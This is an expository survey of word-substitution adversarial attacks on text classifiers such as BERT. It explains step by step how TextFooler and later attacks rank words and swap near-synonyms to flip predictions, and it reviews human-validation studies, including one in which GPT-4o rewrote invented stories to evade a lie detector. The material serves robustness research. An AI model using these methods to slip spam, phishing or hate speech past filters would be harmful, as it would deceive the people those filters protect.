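# Human validation of word substitutions chosen to fool text classifiers

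## How an attack chooses and replaces words

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into classes, such as positive and negative reviews, or spam and non-spam emails. Engineers make one by training a statistical model on thousands of texts that already carry the right label, adjusting the model until its output matches those labels. An adversarial example is a text that someone has altered so that the classifier mislabels it, although it labeled the original correctly. One family of attacks replaces a few words with near-synonyms, using the output of the classifier under attack (the victim classifier) to choose which words to replace. Most people who run these attacks are researchers who want to know how far a classifier can be trusted, but a spammer could use the same method to get past a filter.

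*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) opens with a movie review that reads "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." The classifier under attack, a version of Google's language model BERT with extra training on movie reviews, labelled it negative. When the attack changed "film" to "films", the prediction became positive.

The advice is the same in both sentences. A person who read the first as a negative review would presumably read the second as a negative review with a typo. If so, the attack has exposed a classifier mistake that a reader would not make. But this is an assumption about people, and no step in this kind of attack tests it on them.

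### TextFooler step by step

The attack in that example is a stricter version of TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019). Many later attacks keep TextFooler's general structure, and *destroR* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on Bangla-language classifiers, still lists it as a standard baseline.

TextFooler treats the victim classifier as a black box, with no access to its inner workings or training data. It can submit any text and get back a label with a confidence score between 0 and 1, which serves as the classifier's probability for that label.

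The first job is to find the words on which the prediction depends. TextFooler deletes one word, submits what is left, and records how far the confidence in the original label has dropped. Then it puts the word back and deletes the next. The drop is the word importance score:

importance(w) = P(label | text) − P(label | text without w)

When deleting a word is enough to change the prediction, TextFooler also adds the rise in confidence in the new label to that word's score. These words therefore go to the top of the list.

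Suppose a classifier labels the review "a warm and funny film" positive with a confidence of 0.92. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Word deleted | P(positive) without it (invented) | Importance (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| warm | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| and | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| funny | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| film | 0.66 | 0.26 |

For "film", the calculation is 0.92 − 0.66 = 0.26. Deleting "funny" lowers confidence in "positive" below 0.5, so the prediction flips and the extra term applies. Confidence in "positive" falls by 0.47 and confidence in "negative" rises by 0.47, from 0.08 to 0.55, for a total of 0.94.

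TextFooler then sorts the words by score and removes stop words, the very common words such as "the" and "when" whose replacement would break the grammar. That leaves "funny", "film" and "warm", in that order.

Next it draws up a candidate set for the top word, meaning a list of possible replacements. It looks these up in a table of word vectors, which gives every word in the vocabulary a long list of numbers that reflects how people use the word. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two such lists, pictured as arrows from the same starting point, point in the same direction. It is 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when the arrows stand at right angles, so near-synonyms ought to score close to 1. Jin and colleagues take up to 50 of the nearest words and require a similarity above 0.7. (For the same attack Morris and colleagues give the threshold as 0.5, which would let in a good deal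 more.)

The attack then checks each candidate against two automatic tests, called constraints. The candidate must be the same part of speech as the original word, and the sentence containing it must stay close to the sentence before the swap. To measure closeness, the attack uses the Universal Sentence Encoder to turn each whole sentence into a vector, then compares the vectors by cosine similarity.

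TextFooler then chooses the replacements. Suppose three candidates for "funny" remain, and the classifier's confidence in "positive" is 0.78 with "amusing", 0.70 with "humorous" and 0.61 with "comical". None of them changes the prediction, so TextFooler keeps "comical", which lowers the confidence most, and moves on to "film". Here "flick" leaves the confidence at 0.55, but "movie" lowers it to 0.46 and "picture" to 0.40, and both flip the label. Among candidates that flip the label, TextFooler takes the one whose sentence scores as most similar to the original. If that is "movie", the attack stops and returns "a warm and comical movie", which the classifier labels negative. If TextFooler had run out of words before flipping the label, it would have returned nothing.

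Until the last swap, similarity only determines which candidates are eligible. From those above the threshold, the program picks the one that most weakens the classifier's prediction, even if a closer synonym is available.

Ranking the words by importance makes the attack much more effective. On a set of one-sentence movie reviews, Jin and colleagues cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing about a sixth of the words. When they changed the same share of words but chose them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. On news topics, accuracy was 12.5% after the ranked attack and 80.8% after the random one. The importance scores therefore find words on which the classifier depends, but this comparison doesn't test whether a person would depend on them too.

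### Other ways to score words

Deleting a word can break the sentence's grammar, which may account for part of the change in the classifier's output. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) instead masks the word, replacing it with a neutral placeholder, and measures the resulting drop in the classifier's confidence. Masking otherwise works the same way as deletion.

Both methods cost one query per word before the attack has replaced anything. A typical review from the IMDB movie site, at 215 words, takes 215 queries just to rank. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, count one-word-at-a-time removal among the most widely used methods all the same, and test ways to make it cheaper, such as removing whole sentences first and then searching word by word inside the one that mattered most. Their results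 also show that the basic recipe outlived the models of 2019. Against a classifier built on Meta's Llama 3, plain word-by-word removal followed by synonym replacement reached an attack success rate of 98% on IMDB reviews, at an average of 430 queries. (Attack success rate is the share of attacked texts for which the prediction changes. People's opinion of the altered texts does not enter into it.)

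An attacker with access to the classifier's internals can use gradients instead of queries. A gradient measures how fast the classifier's error would change if the numbers representing a word changed slightly, so a large gradient means the prediction is sensitive to that word. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2025), which ranks words to detect attacks, computes the size of the gradient for each fragment of a word and adds the sizes up. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) reviews A2T, an attack that also ranks words by gradient.

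*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME as a tool for explaining predictions to people. LIME represents a text by which of its words are present. As *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016) explains, it then generates many altered copies of the text, collects the classifier's prediction for each, and fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to copies that stay close to the original. If the simple model is linear, each word's coefficient serves as its importance. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, compared LIME with masking as a guide for an attack. LIME did better on two of their five misinformation tasks, for some victim classifiers, but needed far more queries, even after they cut its sample from 5,000 altered copies per text to 500.

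Some classifiers return only a label, so an attack can't measure how much the classifier's confidence drops when a word is removed. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) instead scores groups of words. It holds a group fixed, scrambles the rest of the text many times, and counts how often the label stays the same. In the review "shaping one great character interaction throughline", keeping "great" alone fell just short of holding the prediction, but keeping "great" and "character" together was enough. A person asked to mark the praise in that line would probably mark only "great".

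### Where replacements come from and what filters them

*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) classifies the methods that attacks use to find candidate replacements. The most traditional method uses WordNet, a database that lists synonyms for each sense of a word. Attacks that use it generally combine the synonyms for all the senses without checking which sense the word has in the sentence.

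TextFooler takes its candidate replacements from word vectors. Ordinary vectors place words close together if they appear in similar contexts, which antonyms do as readily as synonyms. For example, people write "a good film" and "a bad film" in much the same places. The usual remedy is counter-fitting, which adjusts existing vectors to pull known synonyms together and push known antonyms apart. PivotAttack, which came seven years after TextFooler, still takes its candidates from counter-fitted vectors.

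The third source of replacements is a masked language model, such as BERT, which is trained to fill gaps in text. Its suggestions fit the surrounding sentence, which dictionary synonyms often fail to do, but they can change the meaning. Li and colleagues give the example "I like the cat." If "cat" is hidden, "dog" fits just as well. They therefore leave the original word visible when the model generates alternatives (Chiang and Lee describe them as hiding it). In sentiment tasks they also use a synonym dictionary to remove antonyms, because BERT does not distinguish antonyms from synonyms.

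Constraints vary even more than candidate sets. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, rebuilt 16 published attacks in one software library, so that the settings stand side by side. Five that replace whole words look like this:

| Attack | How it picks words | Candidate set | Constraints, besides leaving stop words alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Deletion | Counter-fitted word vectors | Word similarity, part of speech, sentence similarity |
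| PWWS | Saliency, a score related to masking | WordNet | None |
| BERT-Attack | Masking | Masked language model | At most 40% of words changed; sentence similarity of at least 0.2 |
| BAE | Deletion | Masked language model | Part of speech; sentence similarity of at least 0.936 |
| Genetic attack | Evolutionary search, no ranking | Counter-fitted word vectors | At most 20% of words changed; word similarity; a language model that rejects odd phrases |

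Requiring a sentence similarity of at least 0.2 is a much looser constraint than requiring 0.936, and an attack with no constraint on meaning can have a high success rate for that reason alone. Success rates are therefore not directly comparable between attacks with different constraints.

A strict constraint does remove some nonsense. Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler with and without the sentence-similarity test on a review that reads "like a south of the border melrose place". Adding the test changed the replacement for "place" from "mise" to "spot". They present this as the better result, and it is, but although "spot" is a synonym for "place", it loses the reference to the television series *Melrose Place*. Chiang and Lee find that a large share of replacements in attacks of this kind are not synonyms at all. Morris and colleagues had already used human ratings to set stricter thresholds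 two years earlier.

### What people can be asked

Researchers can ask people about the word an attack chose to replace or about the replacement, but an answer to one question does not settle the other.

A chosen word is relevant if people regard it as evidence for the text's label. In "a warm and funny film", most people would choose "warm" and "funny" but not "film", whereas the invented classifier above ranked "film" ahead of "warm". Real scores can look just as odd. In a small study by Liang and colleagues, ten participants compared the words that two attacks had picked and remarked that the attack based on LIME often picked function words such as "of".

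Researchers test at least three kinds of faithfulness when an attack replaces a word. One is meaning preservation, which is whether people agree that the altered text says the same thing as the original. Morris and colleagues show judges both versions and ask them to rate, from 1 to 5, how far they agree that the changes preserve the meaning. They object to the looser question of how "similar" the two texts are, because two long sentences that differ in one word look similar even if that word changes the meaning.

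Label preservation is whether people still assign the altered text to its original class. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, call this validity and test it by showing people a text on its own and asking whether its sentiment is positive or negative. Chiang and Lee use "valid" for a stricter standard that also includes meaning and grammar. Suspicion is whether a reader believes a computer altered the text. Dyrmishi and colleagues ask readers to choose between "Written by a human" and "Computer-altered".

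Morris and colleagues discuss similar issues from the attacker's side and describe four constraints that an adversarial example may have to meet. They illustrate each constraint with a change to Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that violates it.

| Constraint | What it demands | A version that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? |
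| Grammaticality | The change does not damage the grammar | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? |
| Overlap | The two texts stay close letter by letter | Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? |
| Non-suspicion | The text appears unmodified | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? |

Which of the four apply depends on the attacker's purpose. Someone who wants to sneak a plagiarised paper past a checker needs good grammar. People who download a pirated PDF may not care that someone has altered it to get past a filter.

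A word's relevance to the classification doesn't determine whether its replacement preserves the meaning. The swap between "film" and "films" involves a word of little relevance and a nearly faithful replacement. The *TextAttack* paper gives an example in which the word is highly relevant and the replacement still seems fair. "Perfect performance by the actor" became "Spotless performance by the actor", and a BERT classifier went from 99% positive to 100% negative. In another of Morris and colleagues' examples, TextFooler also changed relevant words, but it turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's prediction changed from positive to negative, which was reasonable because the new wording is negative.

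A word substitution can also change a passage's correct label without changing its meaning, as Morris and colleagues point out. Suppose the task is to decide whether a passage is in Modern or Early Modern English, and an attack replaces "why" with "wherefore". The correct label may change to Early Modern English, in which case a classifier that switches to that label is right.

More often, a substitution changes the meaning but not the label. Changing "Melrose Place" to "Melrose spot" loses the reference to the series, but the line conveys about as much of the reviewer's opinion of the film as before. In most tasks, preserving the label is therefore a weaker requirement than preserving the meaning, though in some tasks even a small change in meaning can change the label. The standard example is textual entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The sentence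 "a kid with red hat is running" entails "a kid is running". Jin and colleagues note that if an attack changes the second "kid" to "girl", the conclusion no longer follows, and the correct label changes from entailment to neutral.

A substitution can look suspicious even when it roughly preserves the text's meaning and label. For example, TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction". A reader can work out the intended meaning but can also tell that a reviewer didn't write the phrase.

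### The argument for asking

The case for human validation rests on a few premises, and it helps to take them one at a time.

An attack starts from a text that the classifier labelled correctly and ends with a different prediction. It succeeds only if the correct label stayed the same. With two classes, a change in the correct label would make the new prediction correct. With three or more, the new prediction could still be wrong, but the classifier would have failed on a new text, and the attack would not have shown that a harmless edit fooled it.

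For most tasks where these attacks are used, human judgment determines the correct label. Whether a review is positive or a comment is insulting depends only on how competent readers understand it. Checking whether an edit preserved the label therefore requires asking readers or having a good substitute for asking them. However, whether a news report is fake depends on what happened, and a historian of the language is a better judge of what "wherefore" means than a passer-by.

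Attacks use a set of constraints as a substitute for human validation, which relies on two inferences. A high similarity score is supposed to show that the meaning is unchanged, and an unchanged meaning is supposed to guarantee an unchanged label. Morris and colleagues accept the second inference as a general rule, with the "wherefore" case as an exception. The first is much less reliable because of how the attack selects words. TextFooler may try dozens of candidates for each of several words. Suppose that nearly all of them are harmless and a few reverse the sense of the review. A classifier that works well will keep its prediction for the harmless ones and change it for the few that reverse the sense, and the attack will return those few as its successes. The search therefore concentrates the errors that the constraints let through, and this problem gets worse as the classifier improves.

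Researchers do not generally dispute that human judgement is the standard for adversarial texts. *LBA* (2026), an attack on classifiers that return only a label, states that adversarial texts must be imperceptible to humans, but it maximises a combination of similarity and fluency.

Dyrmishi and colleagues add a practical argument that does not depend on finding a fault in the classifier. Hate speech, phishing and fake news target people. An attacker gains nothing if the edits that get a hateful message past a filter also stop readers from perceiving it as hateful, and a phishing email in strange English may only put its reader on guard. Readers' suspicion matters much more in this argument than in the argument about error, since a classifier that labels "Gargantuan character interaction" negative is wrong however odd the phrase looks, provided that people still read it as praise.

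An unchanged label is enough to establish that the classifier made an error, but a word's relevance to readers can show what kind of error it was. If "film" carries no opinion for readers but still affects the prediction, the classifier depends on something that readers ignore.

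## Whether people and classifiers pick out the same words

One way to test whether people and a classifier depend on the same words is to ask people to guess which words an attack will choose. Liang and colleagues tried this in a survey at the end of their PivotAttack paper.

### Guessing an attack's keywords

Ten computer science students took part in a test comparing PivotAttack with *LimeAttack* (2023), an earlier attack that ranks words with LIME. The students did not know which attack was which. For each attack, they studied ten sentences and the two words it had ranked highest in each, then answered 20 multiple-choice questions. Each question showed a new sentence and five of its words, and the student picked the two they thought the attack would rank highest. An answer counted as correct if at least one of the two words was right.

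Liang and colleagues used a generous rule, counting a student's pair of words as right if it included at least one of the attack's two words. Five words make ten possible pairs, and only three of those contain neither of the attack's words, so a student who picks at random is right 70% of the time. If the rule had required both words, that figure would have been 10%.

Both attacks' scores need comparing with the 70% that students would average by guessing, and the survey is small enough that luck matters a good deal. A student who guesses on all 20 questions gets 14 right on average, but nearly one in four such students gets 16 or more. Ten students who all guess will usually average between 64% and 76%. Liang and colleagues describe PivotAttack as slightly more predictable than LimeAttack, but with ten students, that difference could easily be chance.

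Even a score well above 70% would be ambiguous. One sample question uses the line "greatly impressed by the skill of the actors involved in the enterprise" and offers "greatly", "impressed", "skill", "actors" and "enterprise" as options. PivotAttack had chosen "impressed" and "skill", and LimeAttack had chosen "greatly" and "actors". A student who had forgotten all ten examples and picked the two words that sound most like praise would very likely include "impressed" and be marked correct for PivotAttack. If the other word was "greatly", the same answer would also be correct for LimeAttack. Testing a group of students who had seen no examples would have shown how much of the score came from ordinary intuition about praise.

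The multiple-choice questions measure whether people can predict which words the attack picks, not whether they find those words relevant. If an attack always picked commas, students would work that out within ten examples and score close to 100%, though none of them would think a comma is evidence of a good film.

Liang and colleagues came closer to testing this when they asked the students, at the end, which attack's choices were more reasonable. The students generally preferred PivotAttack, but the question only compared two attacks. They could have preferred PivotAttack even if many of its words seemed irrelevant to them, as long as LimeAttack's seemed worse. Nobody asked the students whether each chosen word was a reason for the label.

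The paper's example shows why that would have been worth doing. In a review that begins "it's hard to resist his enthusiasm, even if", PivotAttack picks "hard" and "resist", while LimeAttack picks "even" and "it". Liang and colleagues call LimeAttack's words trivial. That seems right for "it", but a careful reader could make a case for "even", which signals that the complaint to follow won't overturn the praise. "Hard" and "resist" are praise only as a pair, and a person asked about "hard" alone might well call it negative.

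The less reasonable words were also nearly as useful to an attacker. On one-sentence film reviews from the dataset that supplied the survey's questions, with 100 queries per text, PivotAttack changed BERT's prediction for 30.6% of texts and LimeAttack for 27.2%. Against an LSTM, an older type of network, they succeeded on 37.8% and 36.5%. The two attacks differ in more than their choice of words, so a cleaner comparison is with a version of PivotAttack in which Liang and colleagues picked the words at random. Against an LSTM, this lowered the success rate from 50.6% to 46% on short film reviews and from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp reviews. Choosing the words carefully helped, but most of the attack's successes did not depend on it, so the words the students were trying to guess were of fairly modest importance to the attack.

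### Marking the evidence

People can also mark the words that are their reasons for giving a text its label, before they see which words any model has chosen. The marked words are called a human rationale. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) gathered seven datasets with human rationales, covering film reviews, fact-checking, reports of medical trials and several sorts of question answering, and proposed standard ways to compare a model's words with people's.

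A rationale can be incomplete because the people who first annotated the film reviews marked enough to justify the label, but not necessarily everything that supported it. The reviews average 774 tokens (a token is a word, a fragment of one or a punctuation mark), and an annotator who has underlined eight compliments has little reason to underline a ninth. If a model relies on the ninth, a comparison would count this as a disagreement, even though the annotator would have called the word relevant. DeYoung and colleagues therefore hired annotators to mark all the supporting evidence in part of the collection.

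The usual measure of overlap is token-level F1, which combines two fractions. Precision is the share of the model's words that people also marked. Recall is the share of people's words that the model also picked. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the earlier invented review, "a warm and funny film", a reader marks "warm" and "funny", and the classifier's two highest-scoring words are "funny" and "film". One of the classifier's two words is on the reader's list, so precision is 1/2. One of the reader's two words is on the classifier's list, so recall is also 1/2, and F1 is 0.5. This is only slightly better than guessing, since two words drawn at random from the five would score 0.4 on average.

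F1 also depends on how people highlight. If the reader highlights "warm and funny" as one phrase, precision stays at 1/2, but recall drops to 1/3 and F1 to 0.4 because the highlight includes "and", which nobody considers evidence. F1 penalizes short selections too. An attack that picks two plainly relevant words from a long review will have perfect precision but a low F1, because its recall is low. Precision is therefore the better measure of an attack's choices.

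People don't fully agree with one another either. DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator's marks on 96 film reviews with the majority's and found an average F1 of 0.80. Each annotator's own vote counted towards that majority, so two annotators compared directly would presumably agree somewhat less.

Models fell far short of this. DeYoung and colleagues tested one that first picks out some words and then classifies the review from those words alone, so we know which words its prediction depends on. When trained only on labels, it scored 0.92 out of 1 at classifying film reviews, but the words it picked matched people's with a token-level F1 of 0.32. Training it on human rationales as well slightly lowered that overlap, to 0.29, though such training helped on several other datasets. Across the collection, they found no strong link between agreeing with people and getting the label right.

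Some of the gap on film reviews probably comes from the length of the selections. Still, the classifier correctly labeled the great majority of reviews using words that overlapped only loosely with those people gave as their reasons. A classifier's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether it relies on the same words as people.

### Plausible words and influential words

When a method highlights "film" as the reason for a positive prediction and a reader objects, the method may be wrong about the classifier, or the classifier may really depend on "film". We can't tell which from the reader's objection.

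Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the standard form of the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg criticize researchers for often conflating the two, and give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but has nothing to do with how the program works, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

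Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out human judgment as a test of faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation was accurate wouldn't need the explanation. Measuring whether people perform better with explanations than without doesn't test faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though the highlights didn't show how the system made its predictions. Their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), goes further and calls the pursuit of plausible explanations an ethical issue.

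Asking people about an attack's words can still be useful, but their answers measure plausibility. When the students in the PivotAttack survey called one attack's choices more reasonable, that was not evidence that PivotAttack is better at finding the words the classifier depends on. A designer of explanations wants words that are both plausible and faithful, but a researcher looking for faults in a classifier learns most from words that are faithful and implausible.

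To estimate faithfulness without asking people, DeYoung and colleagues delete the highlighted words and see what happens to the prediction. They call the result comprehensiveness:

comprehensiveness = P(label | text) − P(label | text without the highlighted words)

Comprehensiveness is TextFooler's word importance score applied to several words at once. In the invented review, suppose that deleting "warm" and "funny" lowers the classifier's confidence in "positive" from 0.92 to 0.38, while deleting "funny" and "film" lowers it to 0.27. Comprehensiveness is then 0.54 for the first pair, which the reader marked, and 0.65 for the second. By this measure, the pair containing "film" is the more faithful explanation, though the reader would reject it. An attack that ranks words by deletion selects words that are faithful in this sense, whether or not they are plausible.

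DeYoung and colleagues applied both kinds of measure to the same models, so their results show how often the two diverge. They ranked words by gradient, by LIME and by attention (the weights that a network gives to different positions in a text when it combines them into a prediction). They scored each ranking by how early the words that people had marked appeared in it (higher is better), with a random ranking as the baseline. They also deleted the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averaged the resulting drops in confidence. The table leaves out the gradient rankings and covers the five datasets on which they could run BERT.

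| Dataset | Agreement with people: attention | LIME | Random | Comprehensiveness: attention | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.417 | 0.280 | 0.259 | 0.129 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| Fact-checking (FEVER) | 0.235 | 0.291 | 0.244 | 0.037 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 0.244 | 0.208 | 0.186 | 0.036 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| Common-sense questions (CoS-E) | 0.606 | 0.544 | 0.594 | 0.080 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
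| Textual entailment (e-SNLI) | 0.395 | 0.513 | 0.357 | 0.105 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

On film reviews, the most common test data for word-substitution attacks, LIME's ranking of words agrees with people barely better than a random one. Yet deleting LIME's top words hurts the prediction more than deleting the words that attention ranks highest, which agree with people best. The students who found LimeAttack's choices odd may have been seeing words that matter more to the classifier than to people. Some of those choices may also have been noise, because LimeAttack sees only labels and can make few queries, whereas DeYoung and colleagues could give LIME the model's confidence scores.

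The words that influence a classifier are sometimes the ones people would pick. On textual entailment, LIME ranks first in both agreement with human annotators and comprehensiveness. The texts there average 16 tokens and the annotators highlighted individual words, so the comparison is much more precise than in a long review. Comprehensiveness also somewhat favors LIME, since both work by removing words.

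A second test, sufficiency, keeps only the highlighted words and measures how much confidence the classifier loses. PivotAttack uses a similar idea when it searches for words that keep a prediction unchanged. On film reviews, the loss is 0.097 for attention and 0.093 for LIME, against 0.330 for random words. The classifier can therefore reach nearly the same verdict from the words that people would recognize or from the ones they wouldn't. Long reviews are repetitive, so more than one set of words is enough to indicate the verdict.

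Deletion tests also have a weakness. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that highlighting words one by one assumes that each contributes independently of the others, an assumption they do not endorse. In "hard to resist", for example, the words depend on each other for their meaning. They recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree that may vary with the model, the task and even the individual text. The problem was still open six years later, when *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) noted that different tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

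### Where readers look

Several research groups have compared attention weights with human attention. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) reports that an ordinary LSTM gave 28.6% of its attention to punctuation marks on Yelp reviews and 34.0% on Amazon reviews. A modified version cut these shares to 3.1% and 13.8%, and gave adjectives about 50% more attention than the ordinary one did. When annotators compared the two on Yelp, they preferred the modified version's highlights 72.3% of the time.

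By the time an LSTM computes its attention weights, the numbers it holds for each position already include information from the surrounding words, so the weight on a comma may reflect the phrase before it. The first figure therefore doesn't prove that the ordinary network judged restaurants by their commas. DeYoung and colleagues give this mixing as the likely reason attention is often an unfaithful guide to what a model uses. That fits their results, in which attention beats LIME on comprehensiveness in none of the five datasets. The annotators' preference shows that the modified network's highlights are more plausible, but not whether its predictions depend on more sensible words.

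Eye-tracking records where people look rather than the reasons they give. *Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?* (2022) compared attention weights with eye movements in two sentiment datasets. Both readers and models favored adjectives, while readers also spent time on nouns and adverbs. People concentrated more on adjectives than the model did in one dataset, and less in the other. People and models therefore overlap somewhat, but people have to look at words like "film" to read a sentence, even if they do not count them as evidence.

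Better models do not necessarily have attention more like people's. *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) tracked the eyes of 23 people as they read film plots and answered questions about them. In two older kinds of network, models performed better when their attention was closer to the readers'. XLNet, which is a transformer like BERT and a newer kind of network, performed best of all but did not show this relationship.

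Large language models can also explain themselves in sentences, which allows the same comparison. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) scored explanations from a range of language models for plausibility and faithfulness, and found that models that wrote more plausible explanations also tended to write more faithful ones. This is more encouraging than the results for highlighted words, but it is a finding about differences between models. Within a single model, a persuasive explanation might still be inaccurate. The plausibility scores came from GPT-4o rather than human judges, and the paper urges caution because the sample is small.

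### Texts rewritten to deceive people or a classifier

These studies all compare lists of words, or of places where a reader's eye rested. If people and a classifier depend on different features of a text, it should also be possible to change the features one uses without changing the other's judgment. Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025), in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, ran an experiment of this kind on lie detection.

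They used short autobiographical stories. Some writers described something that had happened to them, while others read a summary of someone else's experience and made up a story to fit. The test set held 243 truthful stories and 262 invented ones. A simple classifier, which counts words and short phrases and ignores their order, distinguished the two kinds with 64% accuracy.

People are notoriously bad at telling true stories from false ones. Participants in the first of the two studies did no better than chance when asked directly how truthful a story was. Kleinberg and colleagues got better results by asking people only how detailed each story was and counting a high rating as a judgment of "truthful". This works because true accounts tend to contain more detail.

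In the second study, GPT-4o rewrote every invented story twice. One prompt asked for a version that would seem more truthful to people and explained that these readers would be looking for detail. The other asked for a version that would seem more truthful to the classifier. It listed the classifier's ten most important words and phrases, including "ago", "year", "recent", "also" and "last", and gave the classifier's current estimate that the story was true. GPT-4o did not rewrite the true stories. The classifier then classified all the stories, and 302 new participants rated ten stories each for detail.

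The participants rated stories from 0 to 10 and didn't classify them as true or invented, so their accuracy can't be calculated. But AUC can be calculated for both participants and classifiers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true story gets a higher score than a randomly chosen invented one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Invented stories | Classifier accuracy | Classifier AUC | People's AUC |
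|---|---|---|---|
| Original (first study) | 64% | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Rewritten to deceive people | 63% | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Rewritten to deceive the classifier | 51% | 0.48 | 0.61 |

Stories rewritten to fool people reduced people's accuracy to chance but barely affected the classifier. Stories rewritten to fool the classifier cut the share of invented stories it caught from 80% to 55%, while people told true stories from invented ones about as well as before, which was not very well.

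This is stronger evidence than an overlap score because it comes from changing the text and observing the effect on both people and the classifier, but it has limits. Kleinberg and colleagues told the participants what to look for, so the experiment compares the classifier with people applying one prescribed rule and is weaker evidence of what readers notice on their own. The classifier was also weak. GPT-4o rewrote whole stories, whereas a word-substitution attack changes a few words, and the results can't be attributed to the ten listed features alone.

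Length may also have helped the participants spot the invented stories aimed at the classifier. These averaged 215 words, against 358 for the true ones, which left less room for detail. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the invented stories aimed at people were also much shorter than the true ones (242 words against 360), and those fooled the participants completely.

Kleinberg and colleagues also checked how much the rewriting changed the stories. Average similarity to the original, measured with sentence vectors, was 0.95 for the versions aimed at the classifier and 0.91 for those aimed at people. A further 244 participants rated how realistically each story followed from the summary behind it, and scored the originals and both rewrites about the same, between 3.83 and 3.89 out of 5. These ratings are a weak test of whether the rewrites kept the original meaning, since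 two quite different stories can both follow from one summary.

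## Why a classifier relies on words that people pass over

The lie-detection classifier that GPT-4o tried to fool relied on words such as "ago", "also" and "last", which few readers would take as signs of honesty. It only counted words and phrases, so it must have learned to rely on these words because they were more common in one class of its training stories than in the other. Larger classifiers also learn such patterns, though the evidence is stronger for some tasks than for others.

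### Accidental correlations in the training data

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, start from a strict view of what it takes to understand language. They call a task a competency problem if no single word, taken by itself, gives any information about the correct label. With two classes, this means that for every word w:

P(positive | text contains w) = 0.5

By this standard even "amazing" should be uninformative, because a fluent speaker knows that it can appear in a sarcastic review or after "not". Real datasets don't meet the standard, because the people who write and select texts favor some combinations of words and labels over others. Gardner and colleagues model this bias by supposing that someone draws a text from a balanced pool and, if it combines the word w with a negative label, rejects it with probability r and draws again. Among the texts with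 w that end up in the dataset, the share of positive ones is 1 / (2 − r).

Suppose that the word is "romantic" and r is 0.2. For every 500 positive reviews with the word, the dataset gets 400 negative ones, so 55.6% are positive. To decide whether such a share could be luck, Gardner and colleagues compute a z-score, where n is the number of times the word appears:

z = (share − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n)

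| Reviews containing "romantic" (invented) | Positive | Negative | Share positive | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 10 | 8 | 55.6% | 0.5 |
| 90 | 50 | 40 | 55.6% | 1.1 |
| 900 | 500 | 400 | 55.6% | 3.3 |
| 9,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 55.6% | 10.5 |

The bias is the same in every row. It looks like chance in 18 reviews but is unmistakable in 9,000, even by the threshold of about 5 that a cautious test of 28,000 words at once requires. Collecting more data in the same way therefore doesn't remove the correlation, and it makes a classifier more likely to rely on it.

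When Gardner and colleagues ran the test on SNLI, a large textual entailment dataset, the two words most strongly tied to the "neutral" label were "for" and "to". To check whether a classifier had learned such correlations, they gave it single words with no other text. Its confidence in a class was higher for the 50 words most tied to that class than for the 50 least tied to it. The gap was 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral, compared with 2.2 points for a classifier trained on a dataset about a hundredth of the size. Gardner and colleagues admit that one-word inputs are very unnatural, and a classifier that leans towards "neutral" when given only "for" may not rely on the word in a full sentence.

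In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of full movie reviews while changing as little as possible. One worker changed "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic". The workers mostly left words with no bearing on the sentiment unchanged, so a classifier that relied on those words ought to fail on the revised reviews.

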